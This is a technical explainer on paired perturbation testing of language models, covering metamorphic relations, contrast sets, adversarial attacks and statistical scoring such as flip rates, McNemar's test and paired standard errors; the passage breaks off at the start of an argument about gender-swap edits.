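# Paired perturbation tests of language models: sentence shuffling, paraphrase, genre shift and entity masking

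## What a paired perturbation test is

A paired perturbation test is a way to find out which features of a text a language model relies on when it draws a conclusion from it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies also use them to sort complaints, screen documents and answer questions about records. The tester changes one aspect of the text, asks the same model the same question about both versions, and compares the answers.

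Take four sentences about an invented employee:

> On Monday Maria Keller told her manager at Halvor Foods that the figures were wrong. He asked her to sign them anyway. She refused. By Friday she had cleared her desk.

The question is whether Keller lost her job over the figures. Most readers will answer yes, although no sentence reports a dismissal or gives a reason for one. They piece the answer together from the manager's request, the refusal, the short gap between Monday and Friday, and the fact that English speakers use "cleared her desk" for leaving a job. An answer of this kind is an *inference*, a term that covers any answer, label or score a model derives from a text. The unaltered text is the *base text*. Now reword it:

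> At the start of the week Maria Keller informed her boss at Halvor Foods that the numbers were wrong. He wanted her signature on them all the same, and she would not give it. Before the weekend she had emptied her desk.

The base text and the reworded version make a *pair* if the same model receives both under the same settings. The rewording is a *perturbation*, a defined change to the base text that leaves the question unchanged. If the model answers yes to the base text and no to the reworded one, some part of the change affected the answer, but one pair isn't enough to identify which part. Besides changing the choice of words, the rewording dropped both weekday names and joined two sentences. If the model answers yes to both, the pair shows only that its inference held for one of the many rewordings a writer could produce.

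Paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the content. Sentence shuffling keeps every sentence but changes the order, so the text might open with the cleared desk and close with the wrong figures. A genre shift retells the same events as, for example, a personnel memo or a diary entry. Entity masking replaces "Maria Keller" and "Halvor Foods" with neutral tags or invented names.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses a simple version of the design, with 677 pairs of problems built from GSM8K, a standard collection of school arithmetic problems. In 341 pairs the edit changes the characters' names, and in the other 336 it changes the number format ("$5" becomes "5 dollars"). The model gets each problem with the same fixed instruction and always picks its most probable next word, so if its answers to a pair differ, the edit is the most likely cause.

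### Comparing a text with itself

If a tester instead writes new stories in another style and the model's average score falls, the new stories may simply be harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this problem with an exam analogy. If one candidate scored 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same gap would be better evidence of a difference in ability if both had taken the same exam.

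Wang compares two models on one set of questions, but the same reasoning applies to one model that answers two versions of each question. An item that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference is significant at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends pairing as a "free" reduction in variance.

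Matching two separate test sets by hand takes a lot of work, and the match is still imperfect. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to write a test set that matched GSM8K. Their annotators wrote 2,108 problems, of which 1,205 remained after checks by a second solver, an audit and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers. People who tried to pick the new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Zhang and colleagues still warned that the two sets were similar but not identically distributed.

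A second test set built with less care can make models look much weaker than they are. Image classifiers lost 11.7 points of accuracy on a replica of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced roughly two thirds of that drop to a bias in how the replica's makers had selected pictures, which left only about 3.6 points to explain.

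### Checking an answer that nobody knows

Nobody can look up whether Maria Keller lost her job. Software engineers had the same problem long before language models, and the paired test comes directly from their solution. Suppose a program computes sines to 100 significant figures. Few people could say whether its output for 1.234 is right. But sin x = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the true value.

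Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the technique its name. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest, but if every road runs both ways, a swap of start and destination must return the same distance. Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. In the notation of later work it has the form

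*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)),

where *f* is the program, *x*₁ the original input and *x*₂ the altered one. If the inputs stand in relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs must stand in relation *R*ₒ. For paraphrase, *R*ᵢ is "*x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁" and *R*ₒ is "the two answers are the same". The approach differs from differential testing, which feeds one input to several programs; *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) draws this line in its tests of document formats, where each commercial system faces only altered versions of its own input.

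Metamorphic testing is attractive because a tester can write a relation once and then apply it to millions of inputs without paying anyone to label them, as Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies that combine the technique with language models. The number of publications has grown fastest since 2024.

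Satisfying a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A sine program that returned zero for every input would satisfy sin x = sin(π − x), and a model that answers yes to every question about every employee will give matching answers on every paraphrase of the Keller text.

### Answers that should stay and answers that should change

The remedy is to add edits that should change the answer. Replacing the last sentence of the base text with "By Friday she had her manager's job" changes the correct answer to no. A model that still answers yes is relying on something other than what happened to Keller, perhaps how stories about employees who refuse to sign usually go.

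Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built both kinds of edit into CheckList, a toolkit for testing language software. Its invariance tests apply an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged, while its directional expectation tests apply one that should move the prediction in a known direction. Both work on unlabelled text. Ribeiro and colleagues used them to test how commercial services, as of late 2019, rated tweets to airlines as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another should not change the rating, but Google's service failed 20.8% of those tests and Microsoft's failed 7.0%. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive, but Google's service failed 34.6% of those tests and Microsoft's failed 0.8%.

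Contrast sets consist mainly of edits that change the correct answer. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits of this kind to existing test items. One item states that an astronaut followed a normal career progression "once she was picked" by NASA; the edited version says "before she was picked", reversing the order of events. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues note that a failure shows the model has not learned the distinction, but success on a handful of edits cannot confirm that it has, because nobody can write every possible edit.

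### Metamorphic relations on language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran a much larger trial in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They screened 1,024 papers, found 44 that spelled out relations for language, and extracted 191 relations covering 24 tasks. Most of these relations require equivalent answers, and the next largest group requires a difference. The researchers programmed 36 of the relations and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two entities in a text. For each task, they used 1,000 items from a public dataset. They made simple edits with ordinary code and harder ones, such as paraphrases, with a language model, Hermes 2. They tested Hermes 2 itself, a version of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, all now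 several generations old.

Over 561,267 tests the expected relation failed 18% of the time on average, and the rate for single relations ran from 0% to 80%. A few of them, from Cho and colleagues' results:

| Edit | Expected answer | Tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same text twice) | Same | All four | 10% |
| Shuffle the sentences | Same | Question answering, relation naming | 14% |
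| Paraphrase | Same | All four | 17% |
| Swap two entities in a symmetrical relation | Same | Relation naming | 6% |
| Swap two entities in an asymmetrical relation | Opposite | Relation naming | 80% |

In the row without an edit, identical texts produced answers that did not match in 10% of cases, presumably because the models vary from run to run and because software had to judge whether two freely worded answers meant the same. The effects of shuffling (14%) and paraphrase (17%) are therefore much smaller than they first appear. The rows are also not strictly comparable, since shuffling ran on only two tasks, one of which, relation naming, had the highest overall failure rate (32%).

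The two entity swaps are more informative. Swapping the names leaves the correct answer unchanged if A is B's sibling, but changes it from "parent" to "child" if A is B's parent. The failure rates, 6% for the first kind of swap and 80% for the second, are consistent with models that usually return the same relation regardless of the order of the names. A test with only answer-preserving edits would have counted this behavior as robustness.

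Cho and colleagues also checked 967 of the failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad edit, such as an attempted misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Others came from comparing the answers, as when "son" and "successor" were counted as different although both correctly describe Charles II's relation to Charles I. In about 27% of all tests, the model passed because it satisfied the relation, even though its answer to the original text was wrong.

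### Whether the right answer survives the edit

A paired perturbation test works only if the tester knows the correct answer after the edit. A perturbation is *label-preserving* if it leaves the correct answer to the tester's question unchanged, so whether an edit has this property depends on the question. The rewording of the Keller text preserves the answer to "Did she lose her job over the figures?" but not to "By which day had she gone?", because it omits Friday.

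A paraphrase may also make it unclear who wrote the text. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) show in *A Ship of Theseus* that researchers disagree about who should count as the author. Some count it as an error when a classifier no longer names the original author after a machine paraphrase, which assumes that authorship survives paraphrasing. Others use machine paraphrases as examples of machine-written text, which assumes that it does not. Authorship classifiers do far worse after a single paraphrase if the original author counts as correct. Whether that is a failure of the classifier depends on the tester's assumption.

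The same is true of smaller edits. One of CheckList's tasks is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Replacing "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions should not change the verdict, but changing a name in only one means they are no longer duplicates. Cho and colleagues show that the effect of a synonym also depends on the task. "Tallest building" and "highest building" lead to the same answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" may raise a film review's sentiment score. The form of the answer matters too, since that substitution would not change a plain label of "positive".

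Testers can check whether an edit preserves a text's label or meaning instead of assuming it does. For the classification tasks in the test suite *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) had annotators label the edited texts without seeing the original labels, and removed items that had become ambiguous. They counted a model as correct if it matched the new label, whether or not that label had changed. Tran (2026) used a language model to judge whether each edit kept the meaning in *perturber*, a software catalogue of 68 edits whose stated purpose is to preserve meaning. Layout changes passed every time, but typos, dropped words and synonyms passed 74% of the time.

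### Attacks and new data

Adversarial attacks also edit a text and check how the model's answer changes, but they search for an edit that achieves a goal, whereas a paired test fixes the edit in advance and reports the result either way. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divide an attack into four parts: a goal (usually a wrong answer), constraints on how far the text may change, a set of possible edits, and a search method that queries the model repeatedly and keeps the promising candidates. In their example, changing "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor" switches a classifier's output from positive to negative.

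The search greatly affects the results. A small sentiment classifier in the same paper scored 77.3% on unedited text, 59.0% under one attack and 2.2% under another that swaps in synonyms. The synonym attack found a damaging set of synonyms for almost every sentence the classifier had got right, but this doesn't show that synonyms usually do damage. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with synonyms without a search, on the duplicate-question task, two classifiers failed about 13% of the tests. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process because people who see a model's answers while writing edits gradually start targeting that model's particular weaknesses.

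A test on unrelated new data serves a different purpose. Zhang and colleagues wrote new arithmetic problems to find out whether models had memorised the public ones. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set, while the leading models of the time showed little change. A new set can show that a skill does not carry over, but not which feature of a text caused the drop. Memorisation can also distort the results of paired tests. Cho and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes answered suspiciously well on badly garbled inputs, and thought the models had probably been trained on the public datasets. A model that remembers the base text can recover the answer from a version that no longer contains the evidence for it, which is a good reason to write new base texts.

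## How the change from the original is scored

Suppose a tester writes 200 short texts like the one about Maria Keller, each with a yes/no question, and one paraphrase of each text that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The model answers 160 questions correctly on the base texts and 150 on the paraphrases. Matched pair by pair, the invented results look like this:

| | Right after paraphrase | Wrong after paraphrase | Total |
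|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original | 138 | 22 | 160 |
| Wrong in the original | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The model got 22 pairs right only in the original (*losses*) and 12 right only after the paraphrase (*gains*). The *net change* is accuracy on the perturbed texts minus accuracy on the originals, here 75% − 80% = −5 percentage points. The *relative drop* is that fall divided by the original accuracy, here 5/80, or 6.25%. A *flip* is any pair on which the model's answer differs between the two versions, and 34 flips in 200 pairs make a flip rate of 17%.

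On yes/no questions, every flip is either a loss or a gain. When more answers are possible, a flip can also be from one wrong answer to another, which is neither a loss nor a gain.

### Net change and relative drop

Net change is useful for estimating how many more errors to expect if texts start to arrive in the other form. It is a poor measure of how stable individual answers are, because gains cancel losses. A change of −5 points could also come from 10 losses and no gains, or from 35 losses and 25 gains.

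Relative drop usually goes by the name *performance drop rate*. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced it for attacks on prompts, because a fall of a given number of points means different things for models and datasets that start from different scores. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) computes it over a whole dataset:

performance drop rate = 1 − (correct answers after perturbation ÷ correct answers before).

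In the example this is 1 − 150/160 = 0.0625. A negative value means that the model improved.

The drop rate divides the fall in accuracy by the original accuracy, so it doesn't show where the model started. A fall from 80% to 75% and a fall from 8% to 7.5% both give a drop rate of 6.25%. The drop rate can also mislead on yes/no questions, where random guessing would score 50%. A model that falls from 80% to 75% loses a sixth of its 30-point advantage over guessing. A model that falls from 55% to 50% loses its whole advantage, yet its drop rate is only 9%.

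*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) describes further problems with computing the rate for each item and then averaging. When an item has several variants, a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives a rate of −7, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875, so a few improvements can dominate the average. If the model got the original wrong and a variant right, the rate requires division by zero. Testers commonly leave such items out, which removes the gains. In the 200-pair example, leaving out the 12 gains would make the average over the other 188 pairs 22/188, or 11.7%, almost twice the rate for the whole dataset.

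Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's *h* instead, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √(new score) − 2 arcsin √(old score).

Cohen's *h* is defined for every pair of scores and gives a rise and the reverse fall the same size. For a fall from 80% to 75%, *h* is −0.12, which is smaller in size than the 0.2 that statisticians conventionally call a small effect. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3 70B scored 37% on the originals and an average of 33% on the variants. The average *h*, divided by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, was −0.04. The average size of the change, ignoring the sign, was 0.15, because most of the rises and falls cancelled out in the signed average.

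### Losses, gains and flips

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) preferred the flip rate in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* because of this kind of cancellation. Their test set, PaRTE, covers textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence probably follows from another. They started from 2,400 older test items and had a language model paraphrase the premises and conclusions. They discarded paraphrases too close to the original wording, and crowd workers rejected those that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. The researchers then read the rest and removed 52 items (4%) whose correct label might have changed even though each sentence still meant roughly the same, which left 1,126 pairs.

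| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0% | 54.7% | 15.3% |
| BiLSTM | 51.6% | 51.2% | 16.7% |
| BERT | 72.1% | 72.6% | 9.5% |
| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 82.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3 | 80.9% | 79.1% | 10.1% |

Every model's accuracy changed by less than two points, yet between 8% and 17% of the answers changed. The bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, became slightly more accurate while changing one answer in seven. Its figures imply that 82 right answers became wrong and 90 wrong answers became right. For RoBERTa, they imply that 52 right answers became wrong and 38 wrong answers became right. Verma and colleagues also found that the share of changed answers was 3.6 to 6.0 points higher when both sentences were reworded than when only one was.

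RoBERTa changed 52 of its 944 correct answers to wrong ones (5.5%) and 38 of its 182 wrong answers to correct ones (20.9%). Much of the difference between these rates comes from the sizes of the two groups. When a model is mostly right and about as many answers change in each direction, the rate has to be higher among the wrong answers. RoBERTa's wrong answers may also have been far less stable, but these rates alone don't establish that.

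Studies also differ in what they count as a "flip". *Fragile Reasoning*, which changed names and number formats in school arithmetic problems, reports flip rates of 28.8% to 45.1% for three small models, but it counts only changes from right to wrong. Readers can't calculate the net change in accuracy from these rates without also knowing how many answers changed from wrong to right.

### Whether the drop is larger than chance

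The 34 changed pairs in the example split 22 to 12. If the paraphrases were as likely to help as to hurt, the expected split would be 17 to 17, and McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual split is. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (22 − 12)² / 34 = 2.94.

Under the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, this gives *p* ≈ 0.09, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time if paraphrasing had no overall effect on accuracy. The test leaves out the 166 pairs on which the model was right both times or wrong both times, because they show no difference between the versions.

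Two variants of the test are in common use. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring, to correct for approximating whole counts with a smooth curve. Here, that lowers the statistic to 2.38. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) computes the exact probability, as for 34 tosses of a fair coin. Both variants give *p* ≈ 0.12 here. The exact version is safer when few pairs change.

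The same fall from 80% to 75% can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many flips lie behind it:

| Losses | Gains | Flip rate | McNemar's statistic | *p* | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5% | 10.0 | 0.002 | 1.5 points |
| 22 | 12 | 17% | 2.94 | 0.09 | 2.9 points |
| 35 | 25 | 30% | 1.67 | 0.20 | 3.9 points |

McNemar's test checks only whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. A model with 40 losses and 40 gains would have a statistic of zero but a flip rate of 40%, so a high *p*-value is not evidence that answers are stable.

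The last column gives the uncertainty of the net change itself. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives the formula, which carries over from pairs of models to pairs of texts. Score each pair −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is −0.05, the average of their squares is 34/200 = 0.17, and the standard error is

√((0.17 − 0.05²) / 200) = 0.029, or 2.9 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −10.7 to +0.7 points. Wrongly treating the two sets of answers as independent would mean adding their separate variances, √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 200), which gives a standard error of 4.2 points and an interval from −13.2 to +3.2. When only the accuracy is known, Wang suggests estimating the paired standard error from the standard error of a single accuracy score, which is usually close to it. For 80% accuracy on 200 items, that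 is 2.8 points. He established this rule on pairs of models, so it is only a rough guide for pairs of texts.

If losses and gains kept the same proportions, about 260 pairs would make the result just significant at the 5% level. A tester would need roughly 525 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size, which is more than many perturbation tests use.

Collecting several answers to each question also makes the score more precise. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model can give different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise, but that was typically the larger of the two in his comparisons. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through a case in which the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from impossible to trivial.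 Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of a model's average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

### Scoring only the items the model first got right

Testers often discard the pairs whose original version the model got wrong, reasoning that it had no correct answer to lose. In the example, that leaves 160 pairs, of which 22 turn wrong. Accuracy then seems to fall from 100% to 86%, a drop of almost 14 points instead of five. Discarding those pairs also removes all 12 gains, and because the score starts at 100% by construction, it can only stay level or fall.

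If only the texts a model first got right are tested again, chance alone can produce a drop. A model that answers each item correctly at random 80% of the time, regardless of wording, would get about 160 of the 200 base texts right. If those 160 texts were submitted again unchanged, it would get about 128 right, an apparent loss of 20%. Over all 200 items, there would be about 32 losses and 32 gains, for a net change of about zero.

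The problem remains even if the model always picks its most probable next word. The model will then usually give the same answer to identical text, so the check just described finds little or no change. But when yes and no are nearly tied, almost any edit can change the answer, and selecting items the model answered correctly under the original wording keeps the near-ties that happened to come out right.

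Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, report accuracy both on all problems and on only those the model first solved, which shows how much the selection exaggerates the drop. They reordered the sentences in 220 arithmetic problems. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 67.3% to 51.8% on all of them, a drop of 15.5 points, and from 100% to 64.9% on those it had first solved, a drop of 35. These figures imply that 52 answers went from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right, a split far too uneven to be chance, so sentence order did affect this model's accuracy. For GPT-4-turbo, which had solved 94.1% of the originals, the two drops are 9 and 10 points, because a model with so few wrong answers has little room for gains.

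The test set was also biased toward showing a drop in accuracy, because a program sped up the work by trying orderings of each problem until one made a model fail. The annotators could use that ordering if it kept the correct answer.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) labels only problems that a model solves every time in their original form. It takes the largest fall in accuracy over seven kinds of edit and labels the problem "robust" if that fall is at most 10 points and "spurious" if it is at least 25. Suppose a model answers each version of a problem eight times and has a true accuracy of 90% on all of them. If it gets a perfect score on the original, any one edited version has a 19% chance of scoring at least 25 points lower. With six edits that leave the answer unchanged, the chance that at least one scores that low is 71%. More answers per version would quickly reduce that chance.

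A tester with a good reason to restrict the items can avoid the error by choosing them with one set of answers and scoring the originals with a fresh set. The random model above would then score 80% on both the selected originals and their perturbed versions.

### Stable accuracy, unstable answers

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, July 2026) built these precautions into a test of how eight models respond when irrelevant text precedes a question. The irrelevant text was about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, invented words made from random letters. The test used up to 500 questions from each of four public datasets: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice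 for each of ten blocks of pseudo-words.

Repetition lets the researchers estimate how *often* a model gets each question right, before and after. They report the net change and two further scores. *Instability* is the average size of the change per question, with the sign ignored. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average fall among the tenth of questions that fell the most. Some results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points apart from the first column:

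| Model | Accuracy without the text | Net change | Instability | Fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's chance of a correct answer fell by about 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions, but its overall accuracy did not change because gains on other questions offset the loss. Across all models and datasets, the highest instability was 13.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, where the meaningless text raised accuracy by 8.5 points. The largest fall in the worst-hit tenth was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3, also on GPQA.

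Both new scores would be above zero even for a model that the extra text did not affect, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate and any error in it counts as change. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the *noise floor*, the change that appears when the text is identical. They drew two artificial groups of answers from the runs without extra text, computed the same scores, and subtracted these from the raw scores. This removed about half of each score for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, where noise accounted for 2.2 of the 4.6 points of raw instability and 10.6 of the 20.6-point raw fall in its worst tenth.

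Picking the worst tenth of questions is also a form of the selection error, since some are in that group through bad luck. To check for this, the researchers used half of the answers to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the fall. GPT-5.4's fall on MMLU-Pro was 29.0 points, slightly above the 26.2 in the table, so bad luck does not explain the effect.

A related problem affected the researchers' search for causes. The change seemed much larger on questions where a model was initially uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.66 between uncertainty and the size of the change. When the researchers estimated the two quantities from separate answers, the correlation fell to 0.21 because the estimates no longer shared the same random errors.

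The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise cannot explain this, because within a single model the changes on one half of the answers predicted those on the other half well (an average correlation of 0.73). A low instability score can also reflect low accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it got just 3.8% of those questions right, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

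The main results come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. When GPT-4.1 had to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in its worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4. So the figures in the table are probably too high for models that reason at length before they answer.

### Several versions of one text

A tester who uses five or ten paraphrases of each base text has to decide how to combine the scores. The strictest rule counts an item as correct only if the model gets every version right. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses this rule, defining robustness as the lowest score over all versions of an item. Because the original is one of the versions, the result cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. The most lenient rule counts an item as correct if the model gets any version right. In the 200-pair example,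 the strict score is 138/200, or 69%, and the lenient score is 172/200, or 86%.

Both scores depend heavily on the number of versions. The random model that is right 80% of the time would get all six versions right on 26% of items, and at least one right on more than 99.9%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a corresponding pattern in real models, with the number of distinct answers to a question rising steadily as the number of paraphrases went from none to five. Strict scores are comparable only between tests that use the same number of versions.

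*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several scoring rules on 13 models. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of arithmetic problems in the original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings. When the researchers took its most frequent result for each problem, it scored 93.6%. The drop from the original is therefore 4.3 points using the average but 0.4 using the majority vote, which discards occasional failures. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's majority score was within half a point of its original accuracy, even though the majority result differed from the original one on 16.5% of the questions.

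*Paraphrastic consistency* avoids choosing a favourite version. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, define it as the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same item. If θ is the share of an item's paraphrases that the model gets right, the chance that two random draws are both right is θ², and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − θ)². Averaged over items,

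consistency = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of [θ(1 − θ)].

Two models with the same accuracy of 80% can differ in consistency. If one gets every paraphrase right on eight items out of ten and every paraphrase wrong on the other two, its consistency is 1. If the other gets four out of five paraphrases right on every item, its consistency is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the lowest possible at that accuracy. The minimum for accuracy *A* is 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*), which rises to 0.905 at 95% accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore cannot have a consistency as low as 0.9, which would be respectable for a model that is right 80% of the time.

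To account for this, Srikanth and colleagues also compute the share of the variance in correctness that comes from wording. The total variance is *A*(1 − *A*), or 0.16 at 80% accuracy. The variance due to paraphrasing is half the difference between 1 and the consistency. For a consistency of 0.9 that is 0.05, so 31% of the variance comes from wording and the rest from differences between items. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the same idea on a larger scale and attributes up to half of the total variance in performance to edits that keep the meaning.

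With few paraphrases, the formula overstates consistency because it counts a paraphrase paired with itself as agreement. If a model gets four out of five paraphrases right, six of the ten distinct pairs agree, so consistency is 0.60, but the formula gives 0.68. When each item has a single pair and answers can only be right or wrong, the share of agreeing pairs is one minus the flip rate, which is 83% in the 200-pair example.

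Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. In most of the problems, a model had to decide whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, it might have to judge whether a woman who has thrown a bowling ball is more or less likely to get a strike, given that the ball dropped into the gutter. Because the researchers had picked problems from the whole range of difficulty, they reweighted the results to match the original test sets. Their most accurate model, a version of RoBERTa, reached a consistency of about 0.9. On three of the four datasets it was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones, so the score depends on how the paraphrases were produced as well as on the model.

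None of these measures separates sensitivity to wording from randomness. The random model has a consistency of 0.68 even if every "paraphrase" is a copy of the original. *Compared to What?* (2026) addresses this by comparing whole answer distributions and by using harmless edits of matching size, which the next section covers.

### When one base text yields several pairs

A set of 200 pairs made from 40 base texts with five paraphrases each contains less information than a set made from 200 base texts. If a base text is hard for the model, its five paraphrases probably are too. All five are also compared with the same answer to the original, so if that answer was a lucky guess, the baseline is too high in all five comparisons.

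The usual formula for the standard error doesn't account for this, so its estimate is too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, and the one that allowed for shared passages was 1.34, three times as large. On another reading test the two differed by only 10%.

In the 40-text version of the example, if the differences within one base text have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.48, from 2.9 to 4.3 points. If the five paraphrases of each text always gave the same result, the standard error would grow to 6.5 points, because the tester would in effect have only 40 pairs.

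To calculate the corrected error from real data, the average difference is subtracted from each pair's difference, and the results are summed within each base text. The corrected error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these totals, divided by the number of pairs. Resampling is the alternative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions at random, each with all of its paraphrases, and recomputes the score for every draw. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) does the same 10,000 times for edited French texts, but draws whole passages where several questions share one. It also adjusts its *p*-values for the number of comparisons, which becomes important when a test includes many perturbations.

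An ordinary McNemar's test has the same weakness because it treats every changed pair as separate evidence. When a text has several variants, a tester should either resample or keep only one of them.

### Graded and free-text answers

Many inferences take a form other than yes or no, such as a rating of how likely it is that Keller lost her job or a sentence about why she left. We can still calculate net change and the paired standard error by subtracting the original score from the new one in each pair and using the differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* warns against the shortcut √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for such scores, because it holds only when every score is 0 or 1 and overstates the error when scores fall in between.

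Counting flips, losses and gains requires a threshold, which can turn a trivial change into a flip. If 0.5 or above counts as a yes, a change from 0.51 to 0.49 is a flip, but a change from 0.95 to 0.55 is not. *The Illusion of Robustness* avoids this problem by using the average absolute change.

When answers are free text, the tester first has to decide when two answers count as the same. Faghih and colleagues sort factual answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a model that declines to answer after a paraphrase has changed its result even if it was wrong before. For arithmetic, they convert equivalent answers such as 0.25 and 1/4 to the same form.

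*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses a different score for each kind of answer. Multiple-choice answers either match or do not, and McNemar's test compares the two versions for each model. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks for a shift across a whole group of models by ranking their changes by size and testing whether the falls outweigh the rises. An automatic grader gives medical answers up to 50 points using a list of clinical criteria. Short answers about a passage get separate scores for exact match, word overlap, and semantic similarity, which gives partial credit for a paraphrased answer.

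Scoring by word overlap can penalize a correct answer in a paraphrase test. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model used. For example, the question might be what Keller did when her manager wanted a signature, with "she refused" as the reference answer. A model that copies "she refused" from the base text scores 1. A model that copies "she would not give it" from the reworded text shares only the word "she" with the reference and scores 0.29. The inference is the same and still correct, but the score falls by 0.71 because the reference answer kept the old wording. A tester can prevent this by adding reference answers in the new wording, or by having a grader judge the meaning without seeing which version of the text the model read.

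## Telling a specific effect from general sensitivity to wording

Suppose a tester turns Maria Keller into Mark Keller, changes the pronouns to match, and finds that the model no longer thinks Keller lost the job over the figures. It is tempting to conclude that the model treats men and women differently. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The edit changed the employee's gender.
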